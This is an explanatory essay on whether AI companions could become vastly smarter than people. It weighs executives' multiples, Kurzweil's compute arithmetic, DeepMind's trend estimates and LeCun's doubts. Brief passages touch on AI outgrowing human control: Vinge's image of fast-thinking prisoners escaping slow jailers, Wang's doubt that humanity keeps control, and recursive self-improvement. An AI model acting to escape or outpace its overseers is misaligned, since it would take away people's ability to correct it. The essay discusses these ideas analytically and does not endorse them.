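# Could an AI companion or virtual person become vastly more intelligent than any human?

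## The claim and the systems it is about

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and in the past decade some executives who fund AI development have begun to put a number on it. Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, expects a machine ten thousand times smarter than people. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, has warned of one a thousand times smarter. A few companies have promised superintelligence to each person. One of them, Character.AI, makes what most people call AI companions, which are programs that a user talks to as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. A companion has a name, a manner and usually some memory of the user. Whether one could become vastly more intelligent than any human depends on what the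 executives' numbers mean and on how much of the best AI ends up in the product.

### The numbers

Son's earliest figure dates from a speech on 27 February 2017 at the Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's yearly trade show in Barcelona. The Japan Times (2017) reported that he expected a single computer chip to have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within three decades. Fortune (2017) and Total Telecom (2017) gave the same figure and compared it with 100 for the average person, a hundredfold difference. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) instead gave an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", or 100,000, but this was probably a slip, since the other three reports agree.

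The speech also contained the closest thing to a method that Son has offered. Total Telecom reported that he expected a processor to have more transistors than a human brain has neurons by 2018, and thirty times more in thirty years. He put the number of neurons at 30 billion. The usual estimate is closer to 86 billion, but the larger problem is that a transistor is a switch, while a neuron is a living cell with thousands of connections, so equal numbers are weak evidence of equal thinking. Son also did not explain how a thirtyfold advantage in number would produce a hundredfold advantage in IQ.

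By 2023 he was comparing AI with all of humanity instead of one person. CNN (2023) reported his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than all humans combined. Read literally, that is a far larger claim than saying AI will be a hundred times as intelligent as one person.

At SoftBank's annual shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, Son gave the figure that stuck when he said artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be ten thousand times as smart as any genius (SoftBank Group, *第44回定時株主総会*, 2024, in Japanese). He added that he did not mean the combined brainpower of ten thousand people. He put AGI at one to ten times human intelligence, where one is an ordinary person and ten is a genius, and expected it within three to five years. He expected ASI in about ten years, after many AGIs had linked up like nerve cells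 and spurred each other on.

Son told the shareholders that he had chosen the figure of ten thousand himself and that nobody else had named a multiple. He said a hundred would do as well, because a genius could no more keep up with a machine a hundred times smarter than with one ten thousand times smarter. So the figure conveys how hopeless it would be to compete with such a machine. It has no unit, and he described no way to check it.

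Son's baseline for comparison also varied. At the meeting he compared the machine with any genius, but in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), a signed message to investors with the same date, he compared it with "humans" in general. He counts a genius as ten ordinary people, so the two versions differ by a factor of ten. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reported the stronger version, ten thousand times the most intelligent person on the planet. In the signed message Son also applied the number to traffic accidents, writing that ASI could cut them to a ten-thousandth of today's level. He gave no reason to think that accidents fall in proportion to the driver's intelligence.

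Son repeated the figure of 10,000 in Seoul in December 2025, at a meeting with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reports that he told Lee the human brain and the goldfish's differ by 10,000 times and that people would become the fish. In the remarks RTÉ quoted, he did not say what the figure measured. Since 2017, his predicted date had moved forward from about 2047 to about 2034, and his predicted gap between AI and an average person had grown from a hundredfold to at least ten thousandfold.

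Son has a large financial stake in AI. In 2017 he said he had bought Arm, the British chip designer, because of the growth of computing, and in 2024 he presented Arm as the foundation of ASI. By October 2026 he had directed nearly US$65 billion of SoftBank funds into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety*. That year he also predicted that by 2040 there would be 100 trillion AI agents, programs that make and carry out their own decisions, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. His investments do not make him wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence beyond his conviction.

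Wang's figure is newer, and he used it differently, in a warning about control. He posted it on X on 22 November 2026, the day after Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859, and nobody had yet checked the proof. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quoted Wang's post, in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang attached no date to the figure, and in the passages reporters quoted he gave no unit or method for it.

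Wang's argument for superintelligence supports a more modest claim than the figure of a thousand. He reasoned that if AI can solve a problem that has defeated brilliant people for 150 years, a lack of intelligence is no longer what holds it back. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quoted his list of what remains: "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". On this reasoning, and if the proof holds, AI should come to outdo the best humans in nearly every field, but the reasoning doesn't establish by how much. It even counts slightly against the figure, because if know-how, infrastructure and slow experiments are the obstacles, extra intelligence may not remove them quickly. Wang expects a wider gap to come from AI that does AI research. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming, warns next year will be critical* (News, 2026) reported his view that AI could soon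 conduct such research on its own and become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself.

### The promise of a personal superintelligence

Character.AI, unlike Son and Wang, was talking about companions. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas started the company, whose app lets people chat with AI characters. By 2023 it was promoting a mission to "bring personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth", according to Futurism. Investors thought a companion company might get there because users' conversations would become training data, which would improve the model and lead to better conversations.

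Character.AI's plan was expensive. In an August 2024 statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024), the company said its goal had required training models from scratch, training them further to suit the characters, and building a platform to reach users worldwide. By then other firms' models had become widely available, and Character.AI said it would make more use of them. Google rehired both founders that year in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In 2025 the new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of the old mission in Wired, "We are no longer doing that." The company now relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, and called its business entertainment. Anand objected to the word "companion" and preferred to call the product a roleplay app.

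Money probably explains much of this reversal. Futurism noted that Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue, while building models costs a great deal. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about whether a superintelligent companion is possible. It does show that a companion's character and its underlying model can come from different companies.

Meta has kept the aim that Character.AI dropped. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it in a public letter in July 2025 on "personal superintelligence", an AI that would know its users well, understand their goals and help to reach them, through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. In an essay of August 2026, which Giella quoted, he argued that the best path to a good future is "delivering superintelligence to everyone", and he objected to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration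 of power. He assumes there that somebody will build superintelligence and is concerned with who gets it. The AI he describes is also closer to an assistant than to a friend, though the two would have much the same components.

### What a companion consists of

A companion is built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces a continuation. The persona is the character the model plays. Usually the company writes a description of the character's name, history and way of talking, and the software places this ahead of whatever the user types. Some companies also train the model on examples of the character's speech. Memory is mostly stored outside the model. The software saves notes or passages from earlier conversations, selects the ones that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. A companion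 may also have speech software or an animated face, called an avatar.

When a user speaks, the software combines the persona, the saved notes, the recent conversation and the new message into one long text. The model writes a reply, and the voice reads it aloud. Nearly all of the problem-solving happens in the model, so a company can make the same character more or less intelligent by replacing the model while keeping the name, manner and memories.

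One sort of virtual person is an AI companion in which a language model plays a real or invented individual. The other sort, a whole-brain emulation, is hypothetical. It would be a computer simulation of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

A model acquires its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next word or piece of a word throughout an enormous quantity of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more probable. To predict well across so much text, the model has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, or from an automatic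 check, such as whether a computer program runs. This difference matters for any claim about passing human ability, because people can reward only what they recognise as good, while an automatic check can reward a solution that no person would have found.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights don't change, and each piece of the reply takes some calculation, or compute. A provider can use more compute to let the model reason at length before it answers, or to run thousands of copies at once, so two users of the same model may get quite different help. Meta has taken a public position on how compute should be used. According to Wang, in a reply that Giella quoted, Zuckerberg wants every laboratory to use the vast majority of it to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research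 better.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Wang recalled in his post the moment in December 2024 when OpenAI's model o3 began to ace one of them, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a fifteen-question contest for strong secondary-school students. A model that answers every question correctly has matched the best possible human score, and the exam cannot measure ability beyond that.

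### Superhuman at what?

A machine can be superhuman at one task and unable to do others. Chess programs, for example, surpassed the world champion in the 1990s but can't write a letter. AGI here means a system about as capable as a typical person on most mental tasks. Superintelligence means a system far better than humans at nearly all of them, though definitions differ in the details. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, required it to surpass "any man, however clever", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, requires that it "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom BGR's *What Is AI Superintelligence?*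 credits with popularising the term, requires that it greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. None of these definitions specifies how many times more capable than humans the system must be.

People who use "superintelligence" loosely can disagree because they mean different things by it. On the day Wang said superintelligence was on its way, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reported. Two months earlier, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had told CBS News that current systems were "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. A single hard proof, even a correct one, would not settle their disagreement, because Mitchell was speaking of general ability.

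### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement starts with the number. Son has applied his multiples at different times to IQ points, to all of humanity and to the gap between a person and a goldfish. It is unclear whether any scale of intelligence exists on which "a thousand times" could be true or false. Someone may reject the multiple and still expect machines to become far more intelligent than people.

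How far AI could surpass people depends on how much room there is above the best human performance, which may differ from task to task. A perfect answer to an arithmetic problem can't be improved, but nobody knows where the limit lies in science or strategy. It also depends on whether AI can drive its own progress. The experts CBS News interviewed generally agreed that the key step would be AI that improves itself without human intervention, but they disagreed about dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that superintelligence would take one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected that even matching people across the board would take years, if not decades.

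The executives' forecasts don't address whether companions would be as intelligent as the systems they describe. Even if a laboratory built a system far more intelligent than any person, a companion would have that intelligence only if its maker could get access to the model, was willing to pay to run it at full capability for one user's conversation, and gave the companion a character that let it show that ability.

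## The case that AI will far outstrip any person

Son and Wang gave their multiples without deriving them. Other people have argued for more than sixty years that machines will far outstrip humans, and some of them explained how they reached that conclusion. They argue that machines can gain speed, memory and numbers in ways that brains can't, and that nothing known about intelligence makes the human level a natural place for progress to stop. The second idea is stronger, but no multiple follows from it. The derived multiples come from counting calculations.

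### From Good to Kurzweil

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought clever people kept overlooking it. His example was the scientist B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method.

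Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. He didn't explain how he reached this estimate, though a lot depends on it. Twice the money might buy twice the hardware, but a sceptic could still doubt that doubling the hardware would turn an average mind into one that far surpasses Newton's.

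Good's paper uses the figure of a million twice, for speed and for value to the world, but not as a measure of intelligence. He expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does. He also took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He thought a machine with fast pulses would probably still need to do an enormous number of things in parallel, because on his figures the human cortex has about five billion neurons with thousands of connections each, all working at once.

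Good expected the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that forecast at a NASA symposium and offered a later one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the term weak superhumanity for a mind equal to a human's but running faster. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do, and argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out within a few years of their own time. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge couldn't say what it would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. He doubted that a dog could arrive at a human insight by living through a thousand years inside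 a very fast computer.

Three decades before Wang, Vinge used the same figure to describe something close to a personal companion. He imagined a willing slave with "1000 times your capabilities in every way", who could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. A servant who needs a thousandth of its time to do everything one person wants can do the same for a thousand people. The figure therefore measures how much work the servant can do, and doesn't show whether it could have an idea that its owner could never have had.

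In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". Unlike Son, he derived his number from a measurable quantity, calculations per second.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil put one brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second (a one followed by sixteen zeros), and so ten billion people at 10²⁶. He expected the world to be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, and a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much, so by then each year's new computers would have a billion times the calculating power of all humanity.

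Kurzweil's forecast that a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much calculation a year as all of humanity performs by the mid-2040s depends on computers getting cheaper much faster than they have. According to AI Impacts, he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He therefore needed a further billionfold improvement in about fourteen years, or a doubling every six months. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a doubling about every sixteen months. At that pace, a trillion dollars would buy roughly a thousand times humanity's yearly calculation in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that the world had "kept on schedule".

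The sequel also shows how easily a figure for calculation becomes one for intelligence. Kurzweil wrote in the introduction that people who merge with AI will have millions of times the *computational power* that biology gave them, but the publisher's jacket promises to enhance "our intelligence a millionfold". Kurzweil had encouraged this confusion in the epilogue to the 2005 book, where he gave the universe's capacity to support intelligence as 10⁹⁰ calculations per second.

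### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind might exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that the group far outperforms anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

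Speed is measurable, so a machine that finishes in an hour what takes a person a thousand hours is a thousand times faster at that job. One can also count the members of a collective, but the count doesn't measure how well they think together. A committee of a thousand doesn't think a thousand times better than one person. Quality of thought has no unit. Nobody can say how many chimpanzees, or how many years of chimpanzee thinking, would add up to a proof in geometry, and the natural answer is that no number would.

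Bostrom thought the differences might not matter in the long run, because any of the three could eventually build the others. But he also thought a quality superintelligence could solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, never would. Vinge made the same point with his example of the dog.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a thought experiment in which Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. He concluded that they would produce a century of progress in an hour. A century contains about 877,000 hours, so he claimed a speed-up of close to a million. A thousand scientists working a thousand times faster would already account for that, so the extra factor of a thousand for intelligence either adds nothing or replaces one of the other two. Kurzweil didn't say what a scientist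 "1,000 times more intelligent" would do that a fast one couldn't.

### What a digital mind can do that a brain can't

A careful recent version of the case comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages that software has over brains and that grow as computers improve. Some are plain facts about computers, and few depend on guesses about future inventions.

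A language model can read several books in seconds. Better hardware can also speed up its reasoning, either by making each step faster or by letting it explore more possibilities in parallel. An AI's working memory can be far larger than a person's. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues see no sign that this is near the limit.

A program can also move to a newer computer or spread over several, while a person is stuck with one brain. A computer can copy the program exactly, including everything it has stored. Training one surgeon takes more than a decade. If an AI acquired the same skill, its owner could run ten thousand copies the next morning and shut most of them down in the evening.

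Copies can also share what they learn. As long as they started from the same weights, they can directly pool the adjustments from their training, so each benefits from the experience of all. People have to put their experience into words, which loses a lot of it. But Genewein and colleagues mention in passing that a recording of what someone else did is sometimes not enough to learn how to act, because the learner can't see what would have happened if that person had done something different.

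The brain has advantages too. It probably uses energy more efficiently, and its slow exchange of information with the world may help it. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people have to form deep ideas about the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can take in far more may have less need for such ideas and may not learn to form them.

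In Bostrom's terms, these advantages mostly concern speed and numbers. A larger working memory might improve quality, since some problems require holding more in mind than any person can. But software's ability to do more doesn't by itself establish that it will think better.

### Ten billion times in ten years

Genewein and colleagues also identified three trends that have held for a decade or more. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in computing hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching the same score takes about a third as much computation as it did a year earlier.

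They multiplied the three growth rates to get the yearly growth of effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they rounded down to ten. Growing tenfold a year for ten years would multiply effective compute by ten billion. They wrote that if all three trends continued that long, for every AI instance that can run today, more could run than there are people on Earth.

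The yearly figures look modest, and their effect over a decade is easier to see one trend at a time.

| Trend | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | about 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| All three | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |
| All three, at the rounded rate | 10 times | 10 billion times |

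The spending trend can't last a decade. If it did, an industry that spends $100 billion in one year would be spending about $950 trillion ten years later, roughly eight times the world's current annual output. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the ten-year gain would be a factor of about three million, which is still enormous but several thousand times smaller than the headline figure.

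The algorithm figure is the least certain, and it matters most. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of a sixfold gain each year, twice their own, and over ten years that difference compounds to a factor of about a thousand. Both estimates also rely on past results. Researchers measure how much less calculation it now takes to reach a level that an earlier model has already reached. For example, later programs could match the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, with a small fraction of the original calculation. This is progress, but it doesn't show how much calculation a new score will require.

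The argument from cost avoids some of this, because it concerns only work that AI can already do. Not counting growth in spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together cut the cost of a fixed task by a factor of about 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues rounded down to four. At a factor of four, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight, and a little under $1,000 in ten. The prices AI companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen faster, by a factor of five to thirteen a year depending on the study, though part of that comes from competition.

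If this holds, then within a decade almost anyone could afford what only the largest laboratories can do now. Genewein and colleagues give examples such as a single AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and another that translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with machines taking over physical work. This seems the most solid part of the quantitative case, because it needs no new abilities and the cost would fall by a factor of a thousand even if the trends ran for only five years. But it is a forecast about price, and running a workload for a millionth of the cost does not make the AI more intelligent.

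### A data centre and a brain

Anyone who claims that a machine exceeds the brain's calculating power by some factor needs an estimate of that power, as Kurzweil did. The best-known recent estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risks. Carlsmith asked how many calculations per second a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. One of his methods multiplies the number of signals that cross the connections between neurons each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, by one to a hundred calculations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. After comparing several methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and unlikely that it would take more than 10²¹.

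Those numbers span a factor of a hundred million, and the uncertainty goes back decades. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Those computers performed about 10¹¹ calculations per second, so the two groups' estimates for the brain were about 10¹⁴ and 10²¹, close to Carlsmith's limits.

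The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt can power about half a million chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, a common type in these data centres, does up to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision often used for training, so half a million of them could do up to about 10²¹. The number of human brains this equals depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used.

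| Estimate of one brain (calculations per second) | Brains matched by a one-gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of Carlsmith's range from counting signals | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵, enough in Carlsmith's view, more likely than not | 1 million |
| 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's figure | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁷, the high end of Carlsmith's range from counting signals | 10,000 |
| 10²¹, which Carlsmith thought it unlikely the brain exceeds | 1 |

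On Carlsmith's central estimate, one data center already does as much calculation as a million brains, so a factor of a million or more doesn't depend on any forecast. The brain still uses much less power for the same amount of calculation. The data center draws a gigawatt, or a kilowatt for each brain's worth of calculation, while a real brain runs on about twenty watts.

Hardly anyone believes that such a building is already a million times smarter than a person, as it would be if calculation and intelligence were the same thing. Carlsmith's figure is for a computer running the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create.

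### From more calculation to more intelligence

The arithmetic doesn't show how much ability the extra compute would produce, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. They think the answer could lie at either of two extremes or anywhere in between. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, ten billion times the compute brings an explosive gain. If each tenfold increase in compute adds only one equal step of ability, ten billion times the compute adds ten steps. Ten steps might still take a system far beyond any person, depending on the size of a step, but they wouldn't make it ten billion times smarter.

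Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Scores on many AI tests have recently risen faster than they used to, and for a decade researchers have been able to predict fairly well how much a model improves when they enlarge it. But no computer is fast enough to play chess by examining every possible continuation, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. Strong chess programs search only a tiny fraction of them, and their ability to pick out the ones that matter came from better methods as well as more computation. Genewein and colleagues also report that letting today's models think for longer improves their answers, but that the gains level off fairly soon.

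They reply that large numbers of AI systems could be enough. If individual systems never get much beyond human level but effective compute keeps growing, it becomes possible to run millions or billions of them, each thinking much faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this wouldn't count as superintelligence, even though no single system would be a genius. This fits their definition of superintelligence as a system that beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

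It is at least possible to imagine testing this definition. But the argument depends on groups of AIs working well together. Human organisations gain partly from dividing up the work and partly from having people who know and think different things. Copies of one model can divide up the work, but Genewein and colleagues write that it is an open question whether thousands of them can also produce ideas that none would have had alone. A million copies might be nearly a million times as productive as one on a problem that splits neatly into pieces, but they might all get stuck in the same place on a problem that needs a single new idea.

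### Why stop at the human level?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, accept most of these doubts but still expect machines to become far more intelligent than people. They explain why in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity that researchers can increase at will. More hardware won't always produce smarter AI, more intelligence won't always produce more power, and progress may hit bottlenecks and plateaus.

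They deny that any of this is a reason to expect the plateau near the human level. Human intelligence has many limits, but people still reached the Moon. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but people are obviously far ahead of chimpanzees. A machine could have limits and complications too and still be as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees.

This is a good argument, and it is more modest than Son's and Kurzweil's claims because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's computing power or on any trend continuing. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on a few hundred calories a day, and it would be a strange coincidence if the limit they put on us were also the limit for machines in data centres. Anyone who thinks progress will stop near the human level has to explain why it would stop there.

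Today's models learn largely by copying what people have written, so their progress might slow as they approach human ability. That would be a reason to doubt this particular method, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that engineers will find others.

The example of the Moon also supports less than it seems to. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Apollo programme, using mathematics and engineering that others had built up over centuries. A human raised alone would look much less impressive beside a chimpanzee. Part of the gap between the species comes from language and accumulated knowledge, which AI systems already take from people. Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to raw intelligence. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there is no known ceiling at the human level, which leaves open whether a machine could be twice as good as the best scientist or unimaginably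 better.

### From the hardest mathematics to everything else

Wang's argument, as Business Today recounts it, starts with a contest for secondary-school students that o3 began to ace in December 2024. He says its hardest problems demand more intellect than the daily work of engineers or business people, but the models still couldn't do that work because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and the ability to carry out long tasks on their own. Over the next two years researchers closed those gaps and, in his view, AI came close to solving coding and became strong at cybersecurity. "[L]ack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

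He then extends the same reasoning to other fields. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field, so if AI can prove it, AI should be able to solve those problems too, once researchers have again filled in the missing knowledge and practical skills. He grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb, and heard a lot about physics. Many physicists, he wrote, would agree that the discovery of the bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. He bases his forecast that AI will do AI research on its own on the same comparison. In a passage that Raj quoted, he wrote that most researchers would agree that such research demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis.

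The precedent does support Wang's argument. A sceptic who said in 2024 that contest problems had nothing to do with useful programming would have been wrong about where things were heading. Still, the argument depends on the claimed proof being correct and on all tasks sharing a single order of difficulty. Wang uses the human order, but the order for computers has always been different. An ordinary computer can instantly multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which nearly everyone would find impossible in their head, yet most robots couldn't tidy a room that a four-year-old can. When a computer succeeds at a task that people find extremely hard, this is therefore weaker evidence that it can do easier tasks than it would be for a person.

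Mathematics is also unusual because a proof contains everything needed to check it, and a computer can do the checking if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. This suits the training method in which an automatic check rewards successful attempts. A new drug or a theory of inflation can't be checked this way.

Wang's argument gives too little weight to practical work, as his own comparison with the atomic bomb shows. The physics may well have been easy compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but building the bomb took more than 100,000 workers, vast factories to produce the uranium and plutonium, and a test in the desert. Wang does list "plumbing, and experimentation" among the remaining gaps, but he expects them to close as they did for coding. Coding was a favourable case because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds. AI research probably fits his argument better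 than most other fields because its experiments run on computers and return a score, while a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

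## The case that present methods will stop short

Wang expects AI to close its remaining gaps the way it closed the gap in coding. Some researchers agree that machines could one day surpass people, but doubt that language models trained by current methods will do so. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind these models, calls language models a dead end. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI but thinks the models lack abilities that will take about a decade to add.

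These doubts are closer to the mainstream than the executives' forecasts suggest. Current models are built with pretraining and reinforcement learning, then used with frozen weights, long reasoning and tools. Genewein and colleagues, who think AI could go far beyond the human level, write that "there is relatively broad consensus that this is insufficient to reach human-level AGI." Researchers are trying to add a much larger working memory, learning that continues after training, and the ability to make sound decisions in situations that change as the model acts.

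The dispute is therefore mostly over how much today's methods need to change. Genewein and colleagues think these methods may grow fairly smoothly into AGI as researchers add parts, though they can't rule out that some faults will need a bigger change. LeCun thinks researchers need a different kind of system. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, falls between them. Whatcott (2025), in *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*, quotes him as doubting that a hundred times more scale would change everything and saying "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Sutskever now runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't think it is out of reach.

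### Learning from what people wrote

LeCun argues that human-level intelligence requires understanding how the physical world behaves, and that text holds only a narrow and abstract part of what people know about that world. He concludes that a system trained on text alone will never reach the human level, however large it gets.

He supports the premise about text with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in Chinese on 30 November 2026 from an interview clip. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is nearly all the text on the public internet, and at about three bytes a token it is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes through the eyes, about as much raw data as the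 largest models get from the internet.

The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of work. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 100 terabytes and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else. LeCun could reasonably answer that they learn about the world through touch and movement, but that would mean the volume of visual data isn't what matters.

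His conclusion also covers less than it seems to, because a proof that text alone is insufficient would no longer apply to the systems that companies sell. Companies now train many leading models on images and audio as well as text. Genewein and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, together with carefully selected data, has begun to use at least as much computing as the original training on text.

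LeCun wants to replace language models with "world models", which predict what will happen in an environment, including the effects of the system's own actions. His preferred design, V-JEPA, learns from video (Storyboard18, *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong*, 2026). It predicts an abstract summary of a scene and ignores unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun left Meta in November 2025, where he thought the teams hired for the superintelligence project cared only about language models. He then founded a start-up called AMI, which has raised $1.03 billion (The News International, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He therefore has a financial stake in his view, as Son does in the opposite one. At a Paris conference in July 2026, LeCun was still calling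 language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

One of his earlier predictions soon proved wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object moves. So far he has been right that enlarging text models wouldn't be enough by itself, which Genewein and colleagues describe as the current consensus.

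Pretraining poses a problem even if LeCun's premise about the physical world is wrong, because it rewards a model only for predicting what a human author wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, with the same mistakes at the same rate. Making the model larger brings it closer to that target but doesn't change the target. The model may know more than any single person because it imitates everyone, but pretraining doesn't reward it for giving a better answer than the human author did.

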